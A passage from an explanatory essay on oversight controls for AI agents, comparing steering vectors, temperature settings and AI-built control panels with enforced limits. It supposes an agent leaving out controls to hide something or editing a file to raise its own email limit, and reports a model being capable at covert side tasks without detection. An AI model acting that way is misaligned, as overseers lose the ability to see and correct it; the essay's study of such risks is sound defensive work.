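A steering vector acts on a model whatever the prompt says, which helped steering resist attacks better than prompts did in tests by Wang and colleagues. But steering changes how likely an action is without ruling it out. If each of 100 attacks independently had a 2 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A vector also works only on the model it was built for, so it would not affect a helper agent running on a different model.

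Setting a steering vector's strength to zero restores the original model, but it doesn't recall emails the agent sent in the meantime. Steering vectors are therefore much more convincing as tools for developers, who can measure their effects over many simulated runs, than as safety switches for users.

### Sampling parameters

Temperature seems to be the least useful of these controls for oversight, because it doesn't target any behaviour an overseer would worry about. An agent that plans to delete a folder may do so at any temperature. The label is also misleading, since many people think a low temperature means an accurate answer.

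A low temperature setting helps people check a system because it makes answers repeatable, so an investigator can attribute a change in the answers to whatever they altered. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had the model always choose its most likely word when they tested their control probes.

Raising the temperature helps a user find out where a model is unsure. Suppose a model gives the right deadline 70 percent of the time and the same wrong date otherwise. If the user asks five separate times, the chance of getting the same date every time is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17 percent, so the answers will usually differ and show the user that the model is unsure. The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. If it gives the wrong date 97 percent of the time, all five answers will be wrong in 86 percent of cases.

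Software outside the model normally applies the setting, so the model can't ignore it. But a product may accept the setting and not apply it. Gemini 3.6 Flash does this without returning an error, which makes its setting much like the fake slider in the feed experiments. When the setting works, users can easily change it back, but the change affects only later answers.

### Tools that the AI builds

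A small tool written for one job can do well on the requirements that are hard to meet with steering vectors. If an AI builds a panel for the inbox agent with a limit of 20 emails a day, the label corresponds to a number in the code. A programmer can read that code, and anyone can test the limit by setting it to 1 and checking whether a second email goes out. The user could also ask for a 10-minute delay before each message is sent, to leave time to cancel it, or have the tool move files to a holding folder when the agent tries to delete them.

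A limit of 20 emails set in a control panel is only sure to stop the agent if software enforces it, for example if the mail software counts the messages and refuses the twenty-first. If the panel merely adds "send at most 20 emails" to the agent's prompt, the limit is a written instruction that the agent could fail to follow. The two panels could look identical, as they do in website builders where some edits change the code directly and others go through a model.

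The main weakness of these controls is that the AI chooses them, so they may leave out something the user needs. In a design tool, the user might miss a better layout, but in oversight, the system under supervision decides what the supervisor can see and change. An agent that doesn't recognise deletion as a risk will probably not build a control for it, and the user will see a panel with nothing obviously missing. An agent that wanted to hide something could simply leave out the relevant control. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

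People can reduce this danger by writing the list of controls themselves, or by having a separate model look for gaps. They also need to prevent the agent from changing the finished tool. An agent with permission to edit files could raise its own limit from 20 emails to 200 if the limit is stored in one of those files, perhaps only because it had 200 emails to answer.
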